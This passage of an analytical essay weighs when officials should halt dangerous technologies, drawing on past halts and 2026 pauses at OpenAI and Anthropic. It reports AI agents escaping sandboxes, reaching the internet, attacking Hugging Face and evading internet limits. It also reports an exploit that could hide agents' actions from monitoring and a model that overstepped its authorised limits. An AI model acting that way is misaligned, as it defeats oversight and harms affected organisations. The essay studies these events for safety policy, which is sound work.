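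After an accident, an official could be blamed ten times as much for a second missed alarm as for a needless halt. The official's threshold would then fall from 1.1 to 0.11 percent. Some of this reaction would be justified, because an accident is also evidence. In the monthly test described earlier, one alarm raises the probability of danger from 2 to 25 percent. But it would be a mistake to react more strongly than the evidence warrants, or to the wrong danger. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 11 attacks because they drove instead of flying.

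### Successful prevention looks unnecessary

Officials who halt in time face a further problem, the preparedness paradox. If prevention works, nothing happens, and people conclude that there was no danger. Suppose officials put the probability of danger at 25 percent and order a halt that prevents harm 90 percent of the time. A year without harm is certain if the systems were safe and 90 percent likely if they were dangerous, so by Bayes' rule the probability of danger should fall only to 23 percent. The year without harm therefore doesn't prove critics' claims that the alarm was false or officials' claims that the halt succeeded. Researchers would learn more by studying the halted systems in secure conditions.

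The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that American companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs, and estimates for the whole world were several hundred billion. Few serious failures occurred when the date came. Sceptics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less and also had little trouble. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that it would have been far cheaper to repair most systems only after they failed.

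The comparison between countries is weak evidence, because countries that did less also tended to rely less on computers and could use software that suppliers had already repaired for other customers. Some faults did get through. After the date change, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome screening results. Engineers could also see the danger directly by setting a computer's clock forward and checking what broke. Many repairs were probably necessary and some of the money was probably wasted, but nobody has established the proportions.

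Quiggin's cheaper policy suits faults that people can repair, such as a wrong payroll, but it would not suit an irreversible AI catastrophe. AI researchers also cannot set a clock forward to see what a future system will do, so a government that halted AI would have less evidence to show its critics afterwards than the engineers had.

### Do voters reward prevention?

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person added about 0.8 percentage points to the party's vote share there, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, had no detectable effect on the vote.

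Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after allowing for interest and wear. The first figure has a wide range of statistical uncertainty, from roughly $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the cost. Both figures are averages, and the best project the government has not yet funded would probably save less. In the 2004 election cycle, the federal government spent only 5 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief.

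Healy and Malhotra suggest several reasons why voters reward disaster relief more than preparedness. Voters cannot see the damage that preparedness prevents, and journalists cover rescues more than flood walls. Relief also tends to arrive as payments to individuals, while preparedness mostly pays for things everyone shares. Neither short-sightedness nor confusion about which president deserves the credit seems to be the main reason. The results were similar when Healy and Malhotra counted only spending in the year before the election, and voters also ignored projects that the government started and finished within a single presidential term.

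Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, challenge the idea that voters do not care about prevention. In their survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention before relief and 20 percent would put relief first. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief. In actual referendums between 1990 and 2022, voters approved 9 of the 11 state measures on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on the ballot.

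The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Gilens and colleagues told people what the governor had spent, whereas real voters mostly have to find out for themselves. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. These findings are encouraging for an official who wants to halt AI and can explain why, but the survey covered floods and epidemics, which people have seen. It is weak evidence of how voters would respond to a danger that has never happened, or to a halt that costs a large share of national income. Healy and Malhotra's result suggests that a government ordering a halt might win more votes by compensating people who lost their jobs than by preventing the catastrophe.

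### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Explaining the facts may not be enough. In the booster study, people showed the same pattern of expected regret whichever explanation of the vaccine they had read.

Some experimental evidence supports fixing a trigger for halting in advance. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students divide a company's marketing budget, then told them that their chosen product was doing badly. Students tended to put less additional money into the product if they had set minimum targets beforehand or expected to be assessed on how they made the decision. Continuing to fund the failing product resembles a government keeping AI running because it has already defended that choice in public. But the students lost nothing by keeping to their targets, while officials may face pressure from an industry that wants the trigger changed.

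Sharing responsibility among several officials makes a halt less frightening to order, but it also makes delay easier, because each official can wait for the others. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students heard over an intercom what seemed to be someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who thought four others were listening. A committee with the power to halt AI could reduce this problem by voting on a fixed date whether to halt or continue and publishing each member's vote.

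Officials can also test themselves by asking whether they would halt the systems if they were running, and whether they would start them if they were off. Bostrom and Ord proposed a similar "reversal test" in 2006. Someone who answers no to both questions may simply prefer inaction, although both answers would also be justified if stopping and restarting the systems were very expensive or disruptive.

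*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test eight AI models for the bias, which matters if officials ask AI systems for advice. In one dilemma, a friend will kill an injured deer to end its suffering only if told to. In the paired version, he will kill it unless someone stops him. The models chose inaction in both versions of 6 to 55 percent of the dilemmas. These rates are higher than usual because the researchers selected dilemmas that bring out the bias, and the models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* also found that models endorsed inaction more often than a representative sample of 285 Americans.

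Lee and colleagues then tried to correct the bias towards inaction by instructing the models to consider moral principles before answering yes or no. This reduced the bias, but sometimes made the models favour action in both versions instead. A remedy for halting too late can therefore cause needless halts, so tests of a remedy should count both errors. An AI adviser may also be one of the systems that the halt would stop.

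Written records address hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that an outcome was more predictable than it was, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. A record of the officials' estimates of p, q, C and L on the day they decided would show a later inquiry what they could have known. In a 1988 experiment by Hal Arkes and colleagues, neuropsychologists who knew the correct diagnosis of a case showed less hindsight bias if they had to give a reason why each possible diagnosis might have been right. The experiment did not test records written at the time of a decision. Officials who expect an inquiry to read their records might also write them to protect themselves.

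A review should judge the decision by that record and ignore the outcome, which is hard to do. In a 1988 study by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, people rated a surgeon's decision to operate lower when the patient died than when the patient recovered, although they had the same information about the risks in both cases. Reviewers could avoid this problem by reading the evidence before learning the outcome, but after a national halt they would already know it.

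Simonson and Staw's students did respond to the prospect of such an assessment, but neither they nor the participants in the other experiments were officials deciding whether to halt a technology. If reviews started only after something happened, they would also cover every halt but no delay that ended in extinction, because no one would be left to review it, and officials would learn to fear halting. To treat halting too soon and halting too late alike, reviewers would also have to examine decisions to continue, on a regular schedule and while the systems were still running.

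## What happened when other technologies and AI systems were halted?

Officials, scientists and companies have halted technologies several times since the 1970s. For the older cases, later evidence gives a rough idea of whether halting was right.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a new Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down, but let it keep flying. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a design change, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two or three years. Boeing was already working on new software. On March 10, 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and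 most other countries followed. The FAA did not ground it until March 13, when satellite data showed that the two planes had flown similar paths.

Waiting was not an obvious mistake on the FAA's own figures. The estimate covered a projected fleet of about 4,800 aircraft and implied roughly one crash per 9,500 aircraft-years if each plane flew for 30 years. Only about 300 were in service on average between the two accidents, so the chance of a second crash in those four and a half months was a little over 1 percent. The expected loss was about two lives, or $20 million at the value US regulators use, and grounding 300 airliners for that long would have cost airlines far more.

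The estimate was probably much too low. If an official had thought there was a 10 percent chance that the true crash rate was 20 times higher, the second accident should have raised that to about 67 percent by Bayes' rule. Investigators later traced both crashes to software that pushed the nose down when a single sensor gave a wrong reading. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, once Boeing had made the software compare two sensors and airlines had agreed to train pilots in simulators. By January 2020, Boeing had already estimated its own costs at more than $18 billion.

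### Volcanic ash over Europe

European authorities were closing most of northern Europe's airspace by April 15, 2010, a day after the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began throwing ash high into the air. Ash had stopped all four engines of a British Airways jet over Indonesia in 1982 and of a KLM jet over Alaska in 1989, and both crews had restarted them only after a long fall. Nobody had established how much ash an engine could tolerate, so the rule was to avoid it altogether. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights in six days, and their trade association estimated the lost revenue at $1.7 billion.

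Several airlines ran test flights without passengers, and the planes came back undamaged. On April 20, with the agreement of engine makers, British regulators began to allow flights through ash concentrations of up to 2 milligrams per cubic metre.

Later evidence supported both sides. Sigurdur Gislason and colleagues (2011), in *Characterization of Eyjafjallajökull volcanic ash particles*, found that the early ash was hard and sharp enough to scour windows and could melt inside engines. But Ulrich Schumann and colleagues (2011), in *Airborne observations of the Eyjafjalla volcano ash cloud over Europe*, reported that a German research aircraft flew for about an hour through ash of roughly 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre without engine damage. The old rule treated the area near the volcano, where the danger was real, the same as much of the continent, where it was small. When a larger Icelandic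 eruption followed in May 2011, airlines cancelled only about 900 flights under the new limits, although its ash was also coarser and fell to the ground sooner.

### Japan's nuclear reactors

Japan had 54 reactors when the tsunami of March 11, 2011 led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Japanese reactors must stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the accident officials did not let them restart, so the last one went offline in May 2012. The halt happened by default, since the government never ordered a general shutdown.

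After Japan shut down its nuclear reactors following the 2011 Fukushima accident, utilities burned more imported gas, oil and coal, and raised prices by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi (2021) estimated that the higher prices led people to use less electricity, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28 percent of the population, and the same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths. They put deaths from the accident itself at about 1,360, nearly all from the evacuation, and concluded that the halt did more harm than good. Counting deaths from the extra air pollution, which they left out, would strengthen that conclusion. But if prices rose partly for other reasons, the halt caused fewer of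 the cold-weather deaths than they estimated.

Their conclusion also depends on how bad the next accident could have been. In March 2011 the head of Japan's Atomic Energy Commission drew up a worst case for Fukushima in which people up to 250 kilometres away, including in Tokyo, might have had to leave. The actual evacuation led to the deaths of about 0.8 percent of some 150,000 evacuees. If 30 million people had left and died at the same rate, the toll would have been about 240,000. On that assumption, the halt saved lives if it removed more than about a 2 percent chance of such an accident over the four years, but nobody knows whether the chance was that high.

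The halt ended one reactor at a time, under stricter rules that took effect in 2013. By the end of 2024, 14 reactors had restarted. That year the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The review kept that reactor closed, but some that eventually passed stood idle for a decade or more.

### Two Covid-19 vaccines

In 2021, regulators had to decide whether to halt a vaccine while COVID-19 was killing people every day. In early March, Austria stopped using one batch of the AstraZeneca vaccine after reports of blood clots, and Denmark stopped using the vaccine altogether. Germany suspended it on March 15 after seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, when doctors would normally expect about one. Chance alone would produce at least seven cases less than once in 10,000 times.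 Regulators monitor many conditions in many countries, so a coincidence somewhere is likelier than that, but this was still a strong signal. On March 18, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and Germany resumed using it the next day.

The side effect turned out to be real but rare, at roughly one case per 100,000 people, and whether the vaccine was worth the risk depended on age. In April 2021 the Winton Centre at the University of Cambridge estimated the effect of vaccinating 100,000 people when infection rates were low. Among people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 intensive care admissions over 16 weeks and cause 1.1 serious clots. Among people in their sixties, it would prevent 14 admissions and cause 0.2 clots. Halting the vaccine was therefore defensible for younger people but a mistake for older people. Germany soon restricted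 it to people over 60.

Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the pauses in France and Italy in *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2* (2021) and found that they would cause far more deaths than the clots would have. The pauses may also have damaged trust. In YouGov polls, the share of Germans who thought the vaccine unsafe rose by about 15 percentage points in a month, to 55 percent. Opinion held up much better in Britain, which did not pause, though Germans might have become more worried about the clots even without a pause.

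American officials paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine on April 13, 2021, after six cases of unusual blood clots, one of them fatal, among 6.8 million doses. Doctors usually treat clots with heparin, which could make these worse, so the pause also gave officials time to warn doctors and look for missed cases. They found nine more. Vaccination resumed after ten days with a warning on the label. In May 2022, after confirming 60 cases and nine deaths, the Food and Drug Administration restricted the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another. The United States had plenty of other vaccines, which limited the harm from the pause.

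### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and by the summer of 1973 some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment, those that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance and those that would insert genes from tumour viruses. They knew of no accident but argued that one was possible. Researchers appear to have complied.

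A conference at Asilomar, California, ended the moratorium in February 1975 by matching precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Riskier work needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. Under these precautions, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health ran the feared experiment. They reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus hardly ever infected mice, and the institutes relaxed their rules.

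In hindsight, the moratorium on recombinant DNA research was largely a false alarm, but it did little harm. It delayed a few laboratories by about seven months, and bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August 2026 pause followed the attack on Hugging Face by agents whose escape the company had taken about two months to notice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out what it did next. It first stopped its most advanced models from running code, or using tools that could reach the internet, on its research computers. It then let each kind of work resume once it met new security rules. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models that it meant to release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward good results.)

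A second trigger was Astra, an OpenAI model that was then unreleased. On August 7 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities, slowed its development and told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Much of OpenAI's work continued, including smaller-scale training, other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

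OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI's new monitoring system is a continuing expense and uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The August changes did not prevent another escape. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which left staff confused about whether they should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.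 That was much faster than two months, but still far slower than the standard OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts, which says staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and decided never to resume the affected run. 北京商报 reported that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for outside developers were unaffected. The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, counting from the incident, although the company decided on the wider pause only afterwards.

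OpenAI exempted safety tests from its 11-day pause in frontier model training, and during the pause it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, and the company fixed them, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Outsiders have less reason than OpenAI to be sure of the repairs. METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, had separately found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

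In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to a Reuters story, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

### Anthropic's pauses and postponement

Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had reached the internet and other systems during three security evaluations, and blamed a misconfigured environment at an outside tester, according to Reuters. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test records, and two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, 北京商报 reported.

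Anthropic halted outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reuters reported on August 31 that the outside tests had resumed after several weeks, but Gizmodo found no resumption date in the company's announcement (*Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*). Most of the reinforcement learning restarted once Anthropic had built software to flag suspicious behaviour, modified so that models would not learn to evade it. Some high-risk environments stayed off until staff could review them by hand, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

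The resources spent on the halt are hard to separate from those spent on other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but Gizmodo reports that the move began in early April, before the July disclosure.

The public learned of Anthropic's halt late. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its own pause twelve days later.

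Anthropic had also suspended its latest models in June, the same month it opened one of them, Mythos, to more than 150 organisations. This halt affected paying customers, some of whom objected. Josh Kamdjou, who runs the security company Sublime Security, said access to Mythos did not necessarily need restricting yet, because understanding a software flaw is very different from using it in an attack, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

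On November 30, Anthropic announced that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had moved the start of pre-training for its next flagship model from November to January to strengthen the company's safeguards first. No incident prompted the delay. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data.) Smaller research projects are continuing, and Amodei expects them to make up for only part of the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

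Anthropic also held back the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei wrote that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. He also wants the law to limit the pace of AI development. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public. A company with less money might find the same delay much harder to sustain.

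### Comparing the halts

| Halt | From first signal to halt | How long it lasted | Known cost | What later evidence showed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX (US) | 4.5 months | 20 months | Over $18 billion to Boeing | The danger was real |
| European airspace, 2010 | About a day | 6 days | $1.7 billion in airline revenue | Ash was harmful, but thin over much of Europe |
| Japan's reactors | Up to 14 months | Years; 14 of 54 back by the end of 2024 | About 4,600 deaths in four years, on one estimate | One reactor failed its review; the risk from the rest is disputed |
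| AstraZeneca vaccine (Germany) | About a week | 4 days | Missed doses, perhaps lower trust | Rare side effect, mattering most for the young |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine (US) | Weeks | 10 days | Small, since other vaccines were available | Rare side effect, later restrictions |
| Recombinant DNA | About a year | 7 months | Delayed experiments | The feared infections did not appear |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 2 months | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run | $4–15 million to investigate, plus delays | Another escape within weeks |
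| OpenAI, September 2026 | Under 3 hours for the run, longer for the rest | Up to 11 days | No figure | Tests found more flaws |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unclear; a review of old records found the incidents | Several weeks | No figure | Too early to judge |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | No incident | At least 6 weeks planned | Delay to the next model | Too early to judge |

Most of the halts ended when a narrower rule replaced them, such as an ash limit, an age limit or a laboratory standard. Europe could have avoided much of the cost by setting its ash limit before the volcano erupted. The cases in the table are mixed evidence on whether halts become permanent. The AI companies restarted most of their work within weeks, but most of Japan's reactors were still off 13 years after the accident, although no law had closed them all.

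### Closing windows and disasters that never happened

Nobody in these cases knew that the chance to recover was about to close. The FAA waited from October 2018 to March 2019 to ground the MAX, and a second crash killed 157 people, but the delay did not reduce the agency's power to prevent a third. Delay did not weaken regulators' power to halt the vaccines or the reactors either. If an AI system could escape a shutdown order, it might be too late to halt it by the time of a second accident. The recombinant DNA moratorium is the closest comparison, because a harmful microbe might have spread beyond recall and scientists acted before any accident. The danger turned out to be small, but one case is very little evidence about how often such worries are justified.

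The AI halts were also too small to give a useful estimate of C, the cost of a full halt. On August 19 Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but that "neither is stopping". Pausing one kind of training for two weeks while ChatGPT keeps running gives almost no information about the losses from switching ChatGPT off. In the older cases, people could also turn to substitutes such as other aircraft, other vaccines or gas-fired electricity, whereas a full halt would remove an AI system and its closest substitutes at the same time.

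Avoided disasters leave no record, so the preparedness paradox applies to these halts too. The paradox is worse when the chance of disaster is small. If companies ordered ten halts, each in response to a 1 percent chance of disaster, there would be about a 90 percent chance that no disaster would have happened without them.

Decisions to wait leave a similar gap. In December 2019, a US House committee investigating the two accidents published the FAA's estimate of 15 further crashes. By that estimate, the chance of getting through those four and a half months without a second crash was almost 99 percent. If there had been no second crash, few people outside the FAA would have heard of the analysis, and nobody would now cite the MAX as a case of halting too late.

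## Can a slowdown or a rule agreed in advance replace a full halt?

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their products running during their pauses. Both companies have since called for limits on how AI develops, and several proposals would write the conditions for slowing or stopping into law in advance. Supporters call this pacing. It would be less disruptive than a full halt, but some of the danger would remain while development continued.

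Suppose a slowdown costs a share s of C, the cost of a full halt, and leaves a probability of catastrophe r. In the running example a full halt leaves 0.1p. The slowdown has the lower expected loss when

(r − 0.1p) × L < (1 − s) × C.

Whether a slowdown can replace a full halt depends on how much risk it removes. If L is 100 times C, even a slowdown that cost nothing would be worse than a full halt if it left over one percentage point more risk than the halt would. If L is 10 times C, the threshold is ten points.

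### Danger from running models and danger from building them

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability that people permanently lose control of AI.

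Both figures come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in August 2026. The group said it was highly uncertain, and Gan treats the 75 percent as its judgement, not an estimate. He notes that estimates elsewhere are lower, including the surveys of AI researchers and a forecast that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent.

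Gan divides the hazard rate into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how far developers advance, not on how long they take. For a mountaineer, state hazard is the danger of each day spent high up, and step hazard is the danger of each stretch climbed.

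Slowing down adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, so it helps only if people use the extra time well. In the model they use it for safety research, which builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that protects against every later model:

hazard rate = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger. Nobody has measured how much knowledge a month of research produces, so Gan infers it from another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that good regulation could cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. This implies that a month of research at a laboratory's usual effort reduces all later danger by 8.3 percent.

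A slowdown could do harm if safety research achieved nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits research on more capable models to 7.7 percent of a laboratory's computing power and lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. Under that assumption, the rule would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

### Promising a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan's regulator promises to keep the monthly hazard from all companies together at or below 0.0492, which allows up to a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe in a month. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This deadline reflects the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted.

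Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down to the ceiling. Each halving would take 2.9 months if a laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, so the work would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months before the deadline. The laboratory could not keep both promises if safety research were less than 0.57 times (17.2/30) as productive as Gan's fitted value.

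Productivity must be at least 0.57 of the fitted value, but that may not be enough, because the calculation leaves no computing power for building the final model. Gan describes a plan that is sure to work in his model if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The laboratory does only safety research for the first 12 months. Its computing power doubles every six months, so it can then repeat the original 18-month schedule with 12.5 percent of its computing power instead of 50 percent, and use the rest for safety research. Gan does not settle whether any plan can keep both promises if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the fitted value.

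At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. The plan is harsher than that figure suggests, because most of the value comes late, when services are much better. Customers receive nothing until month 30, so although this slowdown does the most to replace a full halt, it would feel like a full halt to them until then.

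Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would reduce the loss of services to customers. If regulators could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the laboratory could do only safety research for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, but still about half of those in the first two years. The remaining risk would again be 8 percent.

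Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines what safety research could achieve without delaying AI. If customers gave up 11.5 percent of their services during the takeoff to free computing power for this research, and researchers did most of the extra work early, the risk would fall from 75 to 51 percent. Taking the computing power from research on stronger models would also give safety researchers more time, but customers would wait longer for the better services that come at the end. Which source requires the smaller sacrifice depends on how much computing power customers could take over once development was finished.

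The table compares these plans with a full halt that leaves 7.5 percent. Its last column shows how bad a catastrophe must be for the full halt to be better even if the slower plan cost nothing.

| Plan | Risk left | Full halt is better if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 1.5C |
| More safety research, no delay | 51% | 2.3C |
| Regulation, as the AI Futures Project judges it | 40% | 3.1C |
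| 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power used for safety | 15% | 13C |
| A year of safety research, then the original schedule | 8% | 200C |

Slowdowns compare better with a full halt when the starting risk is lower. If that risk is 25 percent, safety research paid for by customers reduces it to 14 percent and a full halt reduces it to 2.5 percent, so the halt is better only if L exceeds about 9C. The halt in the table also has to last until it is safe to continue.

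### A late pause can do harm

Gan also calculates what one month of pausing is worth. If m is the share of later danger that the month's research removes, A the total hazard still ahead and w the state hazard of waiting, the month reduces the total hazard by

mA − w.

At the start of the takeoff, the net benefit of a month's pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, so the pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points. Later, A shrinks because less danger lies ahead, and w grows because the existing models are more dangerous to keep running. From about month 15.9, another month's pause does more harm than good. Three-quarters of the danger in Gan's scenario arises in the last three months, so a regulator who waited for unmistakable warnings might not pause until a pause no longer helped.

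This result applies to a pause in development that leaves existing models running. A full halt would also remove the state hazard, if officials could still switch the systems off. A slowdown is therefore a poor substitute for a full halt late in the takeoff.

An early pause has a drawback too, because researchers may learn more from stronger models. Gan tests this by assuming that safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff while half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Under these assumptions, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to month 9.2. Starting then cuts the risk by 48 points, only 3 more than starting at once.

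### A limit that moves with the evidence

Gan's regulator knows how dangerous each model would be. Real regulators would have to learn this over time, and companies would usually know more than the regulators. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a regulator in this position. In the paper, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back, and people learn about its dangers both by doing and by waiting.

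The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may go by each date. The regulator raises or holds the cap as evidence arrives, and the company faces no tax or penalty below it.

Suppose the next step would bring a gain of 10 if the technology is safe and a loss of 100 if it is dangerous, and the company would bear only half of that loss. Society should want the step if the probability of danger is below 9 percent, while the company wants it if the probability is below 17 percent. The cap is there to stop the company when the probability is between 9 and 17 percent. If the company's private evidence puts the probability above 17 percent, it will stop by itself, as society would want. The regulator therefore never needs to push the company forward or find out what it knows.

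Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that with the right limit, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly using the regulator's own evidence. This holds whatever the company privately learns, as long as the company is no more cautious than society. No other rule in their model has a better worst case.

Some other rules match this guarantee, but the regulator would later want to change them. For example, it might also promise the company a bonus for going all the way to the cap. It would later do better to cancel the bonus, because without it a company with private doubts might stop early. Economists call a rule time-consistent if whoever set it never has a reason to replace it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that offers the guarantee. The regulator would also have reason to revise a trigger that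 ignored new evidence, whereas an adaptive rule sets out beforehand how the limit will respond to that evidence.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the regulator's evidence. If evidence of danger arrives after the recovery window has closed, even a regulator in direct control would have failed. The model also assumes a single company with no foreign rival, and technology that can stop growing but never shrink. Such a speed limit can therefore stop training but cannot switch off systems that are already running.

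Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm. Their draft dates from June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

### What companies and forecasters proposed in 2026

The AI Futures Project suggests four rules that the US government could adopt, starting with the simplest:

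- a temporary pause, during which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish;
- a ban on using any model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended;
- a cap on the existential risk that each company may create, such as 1 percent a month, as judged by outside assessors.

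The forecasters think a well-run risk cap would be best, because it rewards anything that makes AI safer. A company could meet it by choosing a less efficient but safer design, or by withdrawing a model that had misbehaved. But they call a cap of 1 percent a month "enormously high". American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. If three companies each stayed at the cap, the total risk would be about 42 percent over 18 months and 59 percent over 30. In Gan's model of two countries, a cap on the leading country alone can increase the total risk.

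Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out a plan in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, with desks, badges and the right to publish unfavourable findings. The other steps depended on companies in democratic countries agreeing on limits, which would need an antitrust exemption, and on their governments then negotiating with authoritarian ones, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

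In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei asked Congress for a law requiring companies to assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally. A regulator could ban the release of a dangerous model. Amodei would also bar companies from training or deploying models beyond certain abilities without adequate safeguards, but he left the regulator to set the thresholds, UA.News reported.

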